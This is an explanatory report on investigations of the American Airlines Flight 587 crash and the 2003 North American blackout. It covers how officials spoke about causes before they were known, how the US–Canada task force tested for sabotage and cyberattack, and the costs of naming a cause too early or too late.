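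The theory that the engines had failed lasted about two days. On 14 November, EHS Today's *Flight Showed No Signs of Engine Failure, 'Criminal Acts'* (2001) quoted Black as saying that a first inspection showed no internal failure and no sign that the engines had sucked in birds. In an update on 20 November, the NTSB (2001) reported no evidence of an in-flight engine fire either. The tail fin and rudder were first along the wreckage path, followed by the engines, so the engines came off as a result of the break-up.

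The word "accident" turned out to be right partly because it covers so many possible causes. Blakey was more careful about the engines, saying it was too early for her to advance theories, and the same caution would have suited her statement that the crash was an accident.

Witnesses again reported a fire that did not cause the crash. According to the NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), 198 of 354 witnesses said they had seen the aircraft or part of it burning in the air, but the fin and rudder had no fire damage. The NTSB concluded that the witnesses had most likely seen either escaping fuel catching fire or compressor surges in the engines.

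This time safety investigators questioned witnesses themselves. They had interviewed 40 people by 20 November and were already reviewing more than 100 statements from other agencies. They later mailed 355 questionnaires, and the FBI gave them interview summaries for 141 witnesses. After Flight 800, the NTSB had waited 21 months for its own copies of the FBI's summaries.

### Seven seconds at the rudder pedals

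The tail fin, or vertical stabiliser, keeps an airliner pointing into the airflow, and the rudder hinged to its rear edge turns the nose left or right. On 15 November Black told CNN that the fin and rudder had no marks from an impact. He thought some sort of "aerodynamic event" had torn the fin off. Investigators soon got much stronger evidence from the data recorder, which searchers had already found. The aircraft had lurched sideways three times in its last recorded seconds, and each lurch coincided with a rudder movement.

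The NTSB reconstructed the sequence in detail:

1. At 9:15:36 the A300 met turbulence from the wake of a Japan Air Lines 747. The 747 had left the runway about 1 minute 40 seconds before the A300 did.
2. At about 9:15:51 it met the wake again. The first officer, who was flying, turned the control wheel sharply to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal.
3. Over the next seven seconds or so, the pedals went right, left, right, left and right again. The aircraft swung further out of line with the air flowing past it, which increased the sideways force on the fin.
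4. At 9:15:58.4 the air was striking the aircraft 10 to 12.5 degrees off its nose. The load on the fin had reached about twice the limit load, the highest an aircraft should meet in service, and the fin broke off.
5. The voice recording ended about 16 seconds later.

The wake alone could not have done this. In the NTSB's simulation without any control movements, the wake banked the aircraft only another 10 degrees and pushed it less than 2.5 degrees out of line with the airflow.

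Investigators took longer to establish who or what had moved the rudder. Months after the crash, Blakey told AIN that the pilot, a mechanical malfunction or an electronic fault could have moved it. The NTSB had already recommended better training in rudder use, just as it had made its fuel-tank recommendations in 1996 before it knew what had caused the TWA Flight 800 crash.

Investigators were lucky that the recorder tracked the pedals. American had added pedal sensors to comply with a rule whose deadline was 20 August 2001, less than three months before the crash.

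On 26 October 2004 the Board attributed the loss of the fin to the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed the A300-600's rudder design and American's pilot training as contributing factors. It issued eight new safety recommendations, seven to the FAA and one to the FAA's French counterpart, according to the NTSB's *Board Adopts American 587 Crash Report*.

### Airbus against American Airlines

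By then the argument was about which company had led the pilot to use the rudder that way. Before the crash, Airbus, Boeing and the FAA had written to American with concerns about how it taught pilots to use the rudder to recover from upsets, according to RVS's *American Airlines Flight 587, A300-B4, In-Flight Break-up, New York, November 2001*. American denied teaching the technique that worried them.

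The NTSB faulted both American's pilot training and the design of the A300-600's rudder controls. American's classroom course had encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help level the wings, and a simulator exercise could have led the first officer to overestimate the effects of wake turbulence. The A300-600 had the lightest pedal forces of any airliner the NTSB compared, and its rudder became more sensitive as speed increased.

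The aircraft's history supports the criticism of the design. In 6.7 million flight hours, pilots' use of the rudder pedals had contributed to three cases of excessive load on an A300-600's fin. At that rate, the older A300B2/B4 would have had about four such cases in its 9.8 million hours, but it had none. The numbers are small, and airlines may have trained their pilots differently, but the difference between the two models makes it hard to blame American's training course alone.

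In January 2005 FlightGlobal's *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective* described a public "slanging match" between the airline, pilots' organisations and the manufacturer. Ellen Engleman Conners, who by then chaired the NTSB, complained that all sides had lobbied the Board more than in any other investigation and had delayed its report. Carmody objected that her colleagues had played down the role of training by reversing the order of the two contributing factors, putting the rudder design first.

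### The claim of a shoe bomb

Two months before the Board's finding, Canada's National Post reported that an al-Qaeda member had told Canadian intelligence that a suicide bomber had destroyed Flight 587. The alleged bomber was Abderraouf Jdey, a Canadian citizen who had trained in Afghanistan with some of the September 11 hijackers. The National Post based its story on a secret Canadian memo from May 2002.

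The claim reached the Canadians through Mohammed Mansour Jabarah. Abu Abdelrahman, a Saudi member of al-Qaeda, had told him that Jdey used a shoe bomb like the one Richard Reid tried to set off on another aircraft in December 2001. The Canadian memo described its source as of "unknown reliability". Jabarah had doubted the story until he saw it on a jihadist website, which may only have been repeating the same rumour.

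The NTSB's spokesman, Ted Lopatkiewicz, replied that the agency had seen no evidence of a crime. He said the evidence showed that the fin came off, "not that there was any kind of event in the cabin". The historian Daniel Pipes was unconvinced. In Middle East Forum's *Why Did American Airlines 587 Crash?*, he admitted the information was not "rock-hard" but called it a real lead, and wanted the authorities to check Kennedy Airport's security videotapes for Jdey.

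That check would have been worthwhile, since Jdey was a wanted man and might have been aboard. But his presence would not have shown that he had destroyed the plane. The voice recorder picked up a loud bang at 9:15:58.5, but the NTSB matched it to the fin breaking away a fraction of a second earlier. By then, the pedals had been moving back and forth for more than six seconds. A bomb exploding at the time of the bang could not have caused those movements, and the recorded movements were enough to explain the fin's failure.

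### The new law or clear evidence?

The NTSB became lead agency about two hours after the crash, before searchers had found either recorder, so the physical evidence cannot explain why the first hours went smoothly. The law probably helped, because it gave the NTSB the lead by default and named the one official who could take it away. Blakey also spoke to Mueller immediately about coordinating their work.

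But the NTSB had priority in 1996 too, and the new law could easily have put the FBI in charge. The FBI suspected an explosion that morning, many witnesses had reported one, and the country was on alert after September 11. The Attorney General could plausibly have decided that a crime "may have" caused the crash. The FBI was already investigating the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, which may have made it less eager to take on another large case.

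The NTSB probably stayed in charge after the first day more because of the evidence than because of the law. Flight 587 had crashed on land in daylight, and searchers found the fin, largely intact, on the first day and had both recorders within two days. Most of Flight 800, by contrast, had lain under 120 feet of water. The FBI remained active in the investigation, but by 20 November it had found no reason in the wreckage or the recorders to ask for the lead.

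## What did officials say about the 2003 blackout before its cause was known?

American officials correctly dismissed terrorism within about 90 minutes of the blackout on 14 August 2003. They had reasonable grounds to think nobody had bombed the grid, but hardly any to rule out an attack on its computers. Officials in the United States and Canada also blamed the other country, and most of the details they gave were wrong.

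By 4:13 p.m. more than 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario had no electricity, according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's slides on its interim report. The blackout trapped people in lifts and subway trains, disrupted six major airports and left Cleveland unable to pump water from Lake Erie. In New York, a legal assistant told the Los Angeles Times that one or two people in his office "were thinking 9/11" (*Massive Blackout Hits the East*, 2003).

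### How the blackout began

The trouble started in northern Ohio, on the network of the power company FirstEnergy. At 1:31 p.m. the company lost a power plant that helped keep the voltage steady around Cleveland and Akron. At about 2:14 its alarm system failed, and its operators did not realise. From 3:05 three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and failed one after another. The remaining lines had to carry more current, and between 3:39 and 4:06 sixteen smaller ones failed too. FirstEnergy noticed no problem until 3:42. A neighbouring company, AEP, saw signs of trouble and tried to warn FirstEnergy, which repeatedly rebuffed it. At 4:05:57 an overloaded line called Sammis–Star failed, cutting northern Ohio off from its usual sources of power to the south and east. The resulting surge overloaded lines across the northeast, and the cascade of failures ended seven minutes later.

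### Ruling out terrorism in 45 minutes

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had opened only in March 2003. About 30 of its officials gathered in an incident room in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How New Federal Agency Handled News of Outage*. They looked for unusual surges in internet traffic, contacted governors' offices, fire departments and power companies, and searched intelligence reports for signs of an attack, but after about 45 minutes they had found nothing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Blackout and the Question of Homeland Security* (2003) quotes an International Herald Tribune passage that puts their conclusion at about 4:45 p.m., some 35 minutes after the collapse.

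DHS at first declined to comment and did not release a statement until 5:30, according to a news summary on OODA Loop (2003). The department wrote that "initial reports" indicated "a power system failure not related to terrorism". A senior official later added, "It's not a for-sure thing that it's not terrorism." The statement was correct, and the official was candid about how little evidence supported it. As a precaution, the military sent two F-16 fighters to patrol between New York and Washington, according to Fox News' *Cities climb back from blackout of 2003* (2003).

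Other officials were less careful. The FBI and DHS both said that the outages appeared to be "a natural occurrence", according to the Washington Times (2003). That was wrong, because trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim contributed to the blackout. At 8:24 p.m. Eastern time, President Bush told reporters in San Diego that he thought he could "say for certain" that this was not a terrorist act. He also mentioned reports of a lightning strike at Niagara Falls, which he said officials were still checking (Bush, 2003, *Remarks on the Power Blackout in Portions of North America*). He was right about terrorism, but nobody in his government could have been certain of it yet.

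### Was that too fast to be credible?

A psychologist quoted in the OODA Loop summary thought that 90 minutes was too long to wait for the announcement and that the department hadn't "had enough drills". The more serious criticism came from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay, written about 42 hours after the blackout, which questioned how officials could know that terrorists had not caused the failure when engineers still could not explain it. It asked whether officials had relied on the lack of an explosion, a suspect or intercepted "chatter", and pointed out that nobody had claimed the September 11 attacks straight away either.

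Some members of the public also had doubts. James Williams, a camp counsellor stranded in Lower Manhattan, told the Los Angeles Times, "I think something happened they don't want to tell us."

Robert Liscouski, the DHS official in charge of protecting infrastructure, told Congress on 17 September 2003 that DHS, the FBI, the CIA, the State Department and the White House had reached a consensus by secure video call. They had no physical evidence of an attack and no intelligence pointing to one, though he admitted that the lack of intelligence was "not the final say" (House Select Committee on Homeland Security, *Implications of Power Blackouts for the Nation's Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2005).

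The essay was therefore roughly right about what officials had relied on, but it underrated that evidence. Explosions leave what Liscouski called "more visible signs". If someone had blown up a power station or a row of pylons, staff or neighbours would probably have reported it within minutes, and DHS was already talking to the power companies and fire departments that would have heard about it. The check was still rough, because the blackout involved some 34,000 miles of transmission lines and nobody could have inspected them by 4:45. A saboteur who quietly damaged one line in rural Ohio might have escaped notice for days.

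A cyberattack may leave no visible signs. Liscouski was by then co-chairman of the Security Working Group, which formally investigated whether sabotage was involved. He expected the search for a cyberattack to take another three or four months, because investigators might have to go through terabytes of data. The lack of a surge in internet traffic on 14 August was weak evidence against an attack, since an intruder inside one company's network would not need to cause a surge.

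DHS could have avoided most of the criticism by announcing that it had no reports of a physical attack and had not yet examined the computers. This would have reassured people almost as well, and officials would not have had to retract it if investigators had found evidence of an intruder in the logs.

The hearing also showed how informal the arrangements were. The committee's chairman, Christopher Cox, was pleased that DHS had spoken for the government and asked whether somebody had planned it. Liscouski could not recall. By contrast, the law had named a lead agency for air crashes in advance.

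### The al-Qaeda claim

On Monday 18 August, the Arabic newspaper Al-Hayat reported that the Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigades, a group linked to al-Qaeda, had claimed responsibility for the blackout. The group's communiqué, which Fox News quoted at length, described an attack on two main power plants on Osama bin Laden's orders. The claim was false and easy to check, because plant staff would have known about an attack. The task force later found that none of the 263 power plants that shut down had suffered significant damage.

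The group had little credibility. The FBI had no information that it existed and called its claim of responsibility for the blackout "no more than wishful thinking", according to Mefford (2003) in *FBI Infrastructure Awareness*. The group had also claimed responsibility for a hotel bombing in Jakarta and a plane crash in Kenya, and the following March it claimed the Madrid bombings, RFE/RL (2004) reported.

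Officials had to deny the communiqué, but it did little other harm. The White House's *Press Gaggle by Scott McClellan* (2003) records the spokesman saying there was "still, absolutely no indication" of terrorism. Moments later he said, "We still do not know the cause." The two statements are consistent and together describe the evidence better than the president had on the first evening.

### Lightning, fire and the border

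American officials agreed about terrorism but argued with Canadian officials about where the blackout had started. The table compares their claims with what investigators and plant operators found. The statements come from CBS News' *U.S., Canada Play Blame Game*, CBS News' *What Went Wrong?*, Cohen (2003) and, for the last row, Time.

| Speaker | Claimed origin | Was it right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
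| Spokesman for Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien | Lightning at a power plant on the US side of Niagara | No. The plant's operator had recorded no strike |
| Chrétien's office, later | A fire at the Niagara plant | No. A reporter found the plant running with its lights on |
| Canada's defence minister, John McCallum | A fire at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, then an "outage" there | No. All five of the state's nuclear plants were at full power |
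| Spokeswoman for New York's governor, George Pataki | "Preliminarily", a possible transmission problem from Canada | No |
| New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg | A power failure in northern New York or southern Canada | No |
| An official at Ontario's power company | Not on its own system | Yes |
| North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, by 15 August | The apparent loss of several major lines in the upper Midwest | Yes |

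Canadian officials were right that the trouble had come from the United States, but they kept blaming particular plants that were working normally. McCallum's claim was the least excusable. Pennsylvania's emergency agency had a direct line to each nuclear plant, and its spokeswoman said there was "not even a trash can fire", so one call would have settled the matter. *Canadian emergency system struggles with first test after 9/11* (Ring, 2003) reports that McCallum blamed the general confusion and unnamed American sources. Chrétien's office had no emergency generator, and his aides wrote their first statement by candlelight. But a spokeswoman for Canada's emergency agency said that officials with vital roles could still communicate, so the confusion only partly excuses McCallum.

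Pataki's office had a better reason for its mistake. The head of operations for New England's grid also thought the disturbance had started somewhere on the line between New York and Ontario, though he added that nobody had identified the exact failure. IEEE Spectrum's *Darkness Falls* explains what they were probably seeing. At 4:10:38, power that had been flowing west into Ohio reversed direction and surged around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, towards customers in northern Michigan. In New York, it would have looked as if something in Canada was suddenly drawing power, while in Ontario the surge was arriving from New York. Each side could truthfully say that the trouble had come across the border, but it had started in Ohio more than an hour earlier.

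The guesses hurt Canada's government more than New York's. Ring reports that the Canadians brought up the lightning in response to Bloomberg and Pataki, so a tentative remark in New York helped start a public quarrel. The opposition leader, Stephen Harper, predicted that people would look back on the government's response as inadequate. By Friday McCallum was more cautious and told reporters that the cause was "not a question for today". Bush and Chrétien agreed the same day to investigate jointly, so the quarrel doesn't seem to have done lasting damage.

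### FirstEnergy's defence

By Monday investigators were concentrating on FirstEnergy. The company told Fox News that its line failures alone could not have caused such a large blackout, because its customers had kept their power when the first lines failed. Allen Schreiber, the chairman of Ohio's utilities commission, supported the company, saying that the trees met the industry's height standards and that contact with them "should have made no difference at all".

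They were partly right about the safeguards. The regional body responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's part of the grid had its own software problem that afternoon, and the task force criticised it too. But the task force found that the blackout had spread beyond Ohio because FirstEnergy neither contained the problem nor warned its neighbours, and it also found a tree more than 42 feet tall under the company's lines.

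FirstEnergy could have known on Monday that its defence was weak. Before the collapse, one of its operators had told the regional body, "We have no clue", and complained that the computer was "giving us fits". *Blaster / Power Outage Follow up* (Weaver, 2003) quotes a news report of the call, which a House committee released in September.

### Hackers and the Blaster worm

The Blaster worm, a program that copied itself between Windows computers, had begun to spread three days before the blackout. On the first evening, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a computer security organisation, said he did not think the worm was to blame, according to a second summary on OODA Loop (2003). He argued that the internet was built to survive the loss of any big part. That may be true, but it has little to do with whether a worm could disable a power company. Carnegie Mellon's computer emergency team was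 more careful and said only that no information "at this time" pointed to intruders.

The theory that a hacker caused the blackout lasted because nobody could quickly disprove it. A source close to the investigation told Fox News on 18 August, "I'd be lying to you if I told you it was not possible" that a hacker was responsible. FBI officials told the same reporters that they had no reason to suspect a hacker, but that the bureau was only "monitoring the situation" and had not opened an investigation. Less than three weeks later, the FBI told Congress that it had "aggressively investigated" the outages and was still helping to analyse computer logs. This work made its finding of no intrusion more credible than its earlier statement, though it still called the assessment preliminary.

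FirstEnergy's spokesman conceded that a hack was possible but said that hackers had never caused an outage of any of the company's systems. The next day the security writer Kevin Poulsen reported that another worm, Slammer, had got into the company's Davis-Besse nuclear plant and disabled two computer systems there. According to Gulker's *Did Blaster worm play a role in August 14 blackout?*, the plant was offline and had backups, so nobody was in danger. The spokesman may have been technically right, since a worm spreads without anyone choosing its targets, but he left out the most relevant incident in the company's recent history.

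In September FirstEnergy's chief executive, Peter Burg, told Congress that Microsoft viruses could not infect the company's grid-control computers. But a worm could disable computers without infecting them. Slammer had done this to the Davis-Besse systems, which ran on Unix rather than Windows, by flooding their network with traffic. A company spokeswoman believed that the grid-control network was separate from the corporate one. That would have been a better defence, but no one had verified it.

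Gary Seifert, a researcher at an Energy Department laboratory, said that the Blaster worm had delayed data that utilities were receiving from other networks but had not affected their control systems, according to *Blaster worm linked to severity of blackout* (2003). In November the task force ruled out both the worm and a malicious cyberattack as causes of the blackout, though the delayed data could still have made the situation slightly worse.

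Some experts remained unconvinced. Schneier (2003), in *Blaster and the Great Blackout*, noted that FirstEnergy's alarm computer, its backup and several remote consoles had all failed, and wrote that "it looks to me like a malicious worm". The pattern was suspicious, but a backup that runs the same software can fail from the same fault, so the failures were weaker evidence of a worm than they appeared. In 2008 the National Journal was still reporting that hackers in China had "possibly" triggered the blackout, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2008), in *Did the Chinese PLA Attack the U.S. Power Grid?*

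## How did the US–Canada task force test for sabotage in the 2003 blackout?

Engineers worked out what had failed and in what order. A security team then looked for signs that someone had caused those failures on purpose and found none. Sabotage was almost certainly not the cause, but the main reason to believe this is that the engineers had found an innocent explanation. The security team did not search very hard for intruders and decided it did not need to examine the computer logs where one might have left traces.

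### Two governments, one investigation

President Bush and Prime Minister Chrétien ordered a joint inquiry on 15 August 2003, the day after the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the two governments organised it. The US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, and Canada's natural resources minister, Herb Dhaliwal, led the task force together, each with three colleagues from his own country. On 27 August they announced three working groups:

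- The Electric System Working Group investigated why lines and power plants had failed.
- The Nuclear Working Group studied how nuclear plants had behaved.
- The Security Working Group looked for malicious action.

Each group had American and Canadian co-chairs, and its members included officials from the affected states and Ontario.

Investigators from the US Department of Energy began interviewing control-room operators on 19 August. Three days later the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, began requesting data. Everything companies gave to either body went into a shared electronic store at NERC's headquarters in New Jersey, so they did not have to send anything twice. The store grew to more than 10,000 files. The NTSB had no such store after Flight 800 and could not even get a list of what the FBI had sent for testing.

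Members of the working groups and investigation teams also signed agreements to keep the data confidential and not to speak to the press independently or prematurely. That was a sensible precaution, since the two countries had quarreled on the first day.

Abraham could demand records and inspect premises under two American laws from 1974, but in Canada the task force was only an advisory body and relied on companies to volunteer information. This probably mattered little, since the trouble had started in Ohio. Even with Abraham's powers, the investigators could not get everything they wanted. Most owners of power plants replied to a large data request only after the interim report of November 2003, and many gave little information about why their plants had shut down.

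The task force was less independent than the NTSB, which lets only its own staff do the analysis. NERC's staff helped investigate a failure of the system that NERC was supposed to keep reliable, and experts from power companies served on the technical teams. The chairman of Ohio's utilities commission, who had said in August that contact with trees should have made no difference, sat on the Electric System Working Group. The task force still blamed FirstEnergy's failure to trim its trees, so his presence doesn't seem to have softened the findings.

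Robert Liscouski of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) co-chaired the Security Working Group with William Elliott of Canada's Privy Council Office, so he was partly checking what his own department had said about terrorism on the first day.

### The Security Working Group

The group's narrow task was to find out whether a "malicious cyber event" had caused the blackout or contributed to it. It defined this as "manipulation of data, software or hardware for the purpose of deliberately disrupting" the systems that control and support the generation and delivery of power. Operator errors and software bugs would not count. Worms are harder to classify, because a worm's author may not have been targeting the power company it disables, but the group investigated them anyway.

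Six sub-teams divided up the work:

| Sub-team | Leaders | Main task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber analysis | Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | Look for malicious use of computer networks |
| Intelligence analysis | DHS and the RCMP | Review intelligence and police information for signs of an attack |
| Physical analysis | US Secret Service and the RCMP | Find out whether an outsider or an employee had breached a control room or data centre |
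| Policies and procedures | DHS and Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada | Examine how companies maintained and updated their control systems |
| Supporting infrastructure | A DHS expert and Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada | Check cooling, backup power and telecommunications |
| Root cause liaison | None named | Check each cause the engineers proposed for a link to sabotage |

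The FBI had two officials on the working group but led none of the sub-teams. It was one contributor among many, whereas it had run the hangar after Flight 800. Canada's police co-led three of the sub-teams, even though the early failures had all happened in the United States.

The intelligence team had some reason to suspect sabotage. In late July 2003 the two governments had warned energy companies that al-Qaeda might use explosives against oil facilities, power plants or nuclear plants on the American east coast that summer. But nobody had reported an explosion, and the team found no sign of deliberate damage to power stations or lines. It also dismissed al-Qaeda's claim of responsibility.

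Physical attacks on the lines were outside the group's remit. It offered to investigate any break-in, but none came to its attention. But the engineers visited the places where lines had short-circuited and examined the trees there, so they had a good chance of noticing a line that someone had cut or shot at.

### Following the engineers

The security investigators could not examine every company in the blackout, so they relied on the Electric System Working Group to identify those closest to its causes. They interviewed people from seven organisations:

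- FirstEnergy, American Electric Power and Cinergy, which were power companies
- PJM and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw parts of the grid
- the regional reliability council that covered Ohio
- GE Power Systems, which had supplied FirstEnergy's control software

The engineers had to reconstruct more than 800 events, most of them within about six minutes. Many recorders had not been set to a common clock, so their timestamps could put two events in the wrong order. The task force published a first timeline on 12 September. The security team interviewed FirstEnergy's operators on 8 and 9 October.

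Starting from the engineers' sequence made sense. No hacker could have made FirstEnergy's lines touch overgrown trees, but one could have disabled the computers that should have warned operators in time to prevent the collapse. The security team therefore mainly needed to find out why the computers had failed at FirstEnergy and at MISO, which was responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's part of the grid.

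MISO's failure had an ordinary explanation. MISO used a program called a state estimator to work out the condition of the grid every five minutes. At about 12:40 p.m. an engineer switched off the automatic timer to correct a mismatch, which was normal practice. He fixed the problem by 1:00 and went to lunch at 1:30, but he forgot to switch the timer back on, and a colleague didn't notice until 2:40.

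The program still did not work properly, because it treated a line that had failed at 2:02 as in service. The engineer realized this at about 3:08, but MISO's grid operators told him that their records showed the line working. They learned that he was right only after he asked them to call PJM at 3:29. By then FirstEnergy's first high-voltage line had been out for more than 20 minutes.

FirstEnergy's failure was more suspicious. Its alarm software began to malfunction at 2:14, the server running it failed at 2:41 and the backup server failed at 2:54. The security writer Bruce Schneier had thought this pattern looked like a worm. But the alarm software failed before either server, which fits a fault in the software that then spread to the backup. Technicians restored the main server at 3:08, but the alarms still did not work.

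The security team consulted the software's supplier, which had since told its customers how to deal with the fault. This advice is fairly good evidence of an ordinary bug, since the supplier would have had less reason to warn other customers if a hacker had damaged the software at one company.

The engineers chose where the security team looked, so an intruder who falsified their data could have led them to send the team to the wrong company. This is unlikely, because the engineers compared records from many companies with recorded telephone calls and with equipment in the field. An intruder would have had to alter many separate records consistently.

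### The Blaster study

The Blaster worm was spreading at the time and was an obvious possible cause. The National Communications System, a part of DHS, had modelled internet traffic to see whether the worm's activity correlated with the power failure. The cyber team reviewed this study and concluded that worms and viruses had not significantly affected the generation or delivery of power.

In its summary, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force went slightly further than the cyber team, saying there was no evidence of any effect on the power systems of the companies directly involved. The cyber team's version is safer because it allows for the data delays that Gary Seifert attributed to Blaster.

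A model of internet traffic could reveal little about what had happened inside FirstEnergy's network, so the interviews and the history of the alarm software were better evidence. There was a recent reason to take worms seriously, because NERC had found that the Slammer worm blocked commands that operated other utilities' equipment in January 2003, although it caused no power cuts.

### The logs nobody thought necessary

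The Security Working Group decided it did not need to analyse logs from routers, firewalls, intrusion-detection systems or the computers that controlled the grid. It relied on interviews, telephone transcripts, the engineers' documents, and information from police and intelligence agencies. After the interim report, it collected no more data but conducted further interviews and analysis.

This search was much smaller than the months of work Liscouski had led Congress to expect. The FBI had told Congress it was helping to analyse computer logs, so someone may have examined a few.

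The decision can reasonably be defended. By November the engineers could explain the whole blackout without an intruder, and searching the logs of several companies would have required many skilled people. Intruders can also delete logs, so finding no trace of one would not have ruled out an intrusion.

The group's own findings undermined the evidence it used instead. Some of the companies had left unnecessary software services running and kept poor track of security updates. Some technicians responsible for the grid-control systems could not run forensic tests on them. Companies also reported security incidents inconsistently, even to their own security staff. If a company could not detect an intruder, interviewing its employees would not reveal one. FirstEnergy's logs, at least, were worth examining, because its alarms were the only place where a hacker could have made a decisive difference.

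The task force also worded its conclusion inconsistently. It wrote that the data gave "sufficient certainty to exclude the probability" of a malicious cyber event, but elsewhere in the same chapter it said that an attack "cannot be ruled out entirely". The second statement is closer to what the evidence supported.

The findings applied only to the organisations surveyed. The early failures were at those companies, so this limit does not seriously weaken the explanation of how the blackout began. It does more to weaken the claim that no malicious action had contributed, because the security team did not visit the owners of most of the power plants that shut down.

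### What the security team recommended

The group made 15 recommendations. The task force merged two with the engineers' proposals and published the other 13 separately. Several were basic, such as checking contractors' backgrounds and requiring escorts for cleaners and office staff near sensitive equipment. Others addressed the problems of investigating an attack, calling on companies to get better at detecting intruders and doing forensic work on their own control systems.

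The group also wanted companies to report incidents consistently through a central body run by NERC. Some companies were reluctant to share information because they feared freedom-of-information laws would make it public. A 2002 law was about to remove most of that worry in the United States, while Canada was still reviewing its options.

The most important proposal was to make NERC's cybersecurity standards compulsory. NERC had issued a temporary standard on 13 August 2003, the day before the blackout. Permanent standards took effect in June 2006, but by the end of that month NERC had not submitted them to the American regulator for approval, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006). The report divided the security recommendations into 14 parts and counted three as fully implemented and 11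 as waiting for regulators.

Progress on forensic skills looked limited. NERC's security committee had discussed case studies at its meetings, including how to seize electronic evidence, and was to pass useful information on to the industry. That might help a company preserve its logs, but the company would still need staff who could analyse them.

### Recommendation 14

The task force had been set up from scratch. So that future investigators would not have to do the same, its members proposed in Recommendation 14 that the United States, Canada and Mexico agree on a standing framework for investigating blackouts. They modeled it on an arrangement that NASA created after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 and used immediately when it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

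The governments had made only partial progress by September 2006. Canada had drafted an emergency plan for energy shortages and major power failures, and the US Department of Energy had reviewed what data a future inquiry would need. The most concrete result came from NERC, whose board approved procedures in May 2005 for investigating blackouts. The board also approved a plan to routinely collect data from recorders set to a common clock, roughly equivalent to an aircraft's flight recorders.

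The table compares Recommendation 14 with the arrangements that followed. The details of NERC's procedures come from the 2014 version, published by NERC (2014).

| What the task force wanted agreed in advance | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| When to start an investigation | NERC's chief executive decides whether a blackout needs a NERC-level analysis |
| Who sits on a government task force | The president and prime minister decide at the time whether their governments should take part |
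| Who orders companies to preserve records | NERC sends affected companies a formal notice if it and government agencies want further criminal analysis |
| How to keep data confidential | Investigators sign a standard agreement |
| What experts to include | A list of typical teams, with one for physical and cyber security "if needed" |

NERC has to judge early, with government agencies, whether criminals or terrorists caused a blackout, because operators may need to restore power differently if an attack is still under way. But the procedures have no equivalent of the Attorney General's decision in an air crash. NERC must notify the appropriate agencies and coordinate with them, and the agencies are mainly to provide oversight and support. That arrangement works well when the cause is an accident, such as a fallen tree. But if the FBI thought somebody had attacked the grid, it would hardly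 accept a supporting role, and it would have to negotiate with NERC in the middle of an emergency.

The procedures also require investigators to refer any possible breach of the rules to NERC's director of compliance. This gives grid operators speaking to NERC a reason to keep quiet that people interviewed by the NTSB don't have, because the NTSB cannot punish them.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

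Three separate inquiries followed the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The Spanish government appointed a committee that included a cybersecurity group, and a panel of European experts studied the grid failure. The day after the blackout, a Spanish judge opened a terrorism inquiry to find out whether computer sabotage was to blame.

That June, the government's committee reported that a chain of excessive voltages had caused the blackout and that it had found no sign of a cyberattack. The judge shelved the terrorism case about seven months later, in January 2026.

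The European panel came closest to what Recommendation 14 proposed. European rules already required a panel after a blackout of that size, so nobody had to devise one in the first week. North America's governments had left their own participation to be decided case by case.

### When is a joint body better?

The best argument for a joint body is that the security team needs the engineers' work. The 2003 investigators could have spent months checking companies caught up only in the final minutes if they hadn't known which computers mattered. A separate team would have had to put the 800 events in order itself or wait for the engineers to finish.

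A joint body also helps when two governments are likely to disagree. Egypt and the United States ended the EgyptAir 990 investigation with opposite conclusions. The United States and Canada blamed each other on the first evening of the 2003 blackout, but later published a single account. They might have agreed anyway once the evidence pointed so clearly to Ohio, but shared data left much less room for conflicting accounts.

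Parallel inquiries become more attractive once there is a suspect. The physical team considered whether an employee had sabotaged the computers. If it had found evidence against a FirstEnergy employee, it could hardly have put it in records that industry experts were using. The criminal investigators would have needed their own files and probably their own interviews.

Independence is another reason to have a second inquiry. A task force of ministers and regulators is poorly suited to judging its own members' policies. Some people argued in 2003 that opening electricity markets to competition had made the grid less reliable, and the task force included the chairman of the agency that regulated America's wholesale power market. The task force recommended an independent study of the question. The two energy departments instead invited papers from industry leaders and other experts, held two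 workshops and counted the recommendation as fully implemented. A judge is more independent of the energy ministry, which is an advantage even if the inquiry finds nothing.

Parallel inquiries also do less damage after a blackout than after a plane crash, because most of the evidence is data. Investigators can copy a log for both the police and the engineers, but they can cut a piece of fuselage only once. In Spain, the main drawback was probably duplicated work.

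A good compromise would be to gather the facts jointly and keep the security team's sensitive material separate. Police could then take copies and open their own case if they found a suspect. For this to work, someone has to order companies on the first day to save their logs, before anyone knows whether the logs will matter.

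## What does it cost to name a cause too early, or too late?

Ordering a company to save its computer logs is a small burden, even if nobody ever reads them. Telling the public that a disaster was an attack, or that it was not, can do great harm if the claim is wrong, and a correction rarely undoes all of it. On the first day, "we don't know yet" is usually the safest thing to say. It becomes riskier when people are frightened or when the wait lasts for months.

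### Who pays for each mistake

| Statement | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| "Attack", when it was an accident | Innocent people who come under suspicion, and passengers on other aircraft with the same fault if repairs have to wait |
| "Accident", when it was an attack | The attacker's next victims, and the pilots, mechanics or manufacturers who get the blame |
| "Not known" | Relatives who want an explanation, companies whose products stay under suspicion, and a public that has only rumours to go on |

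An official who names the wrong cause often suffers little of the resulting harm. After TWA Flight 800, Schiliro worried about the criticism the FBI would deserve if it missed a bomber. If the bureau had wrongly blamed a bomb, much of the harm would have fallen on people flying in other 747s. Each agency therefore tends to fear one mistake more than the other. Companies also prefer some findings to others, since a missile would have cleared Boeing and TWA.

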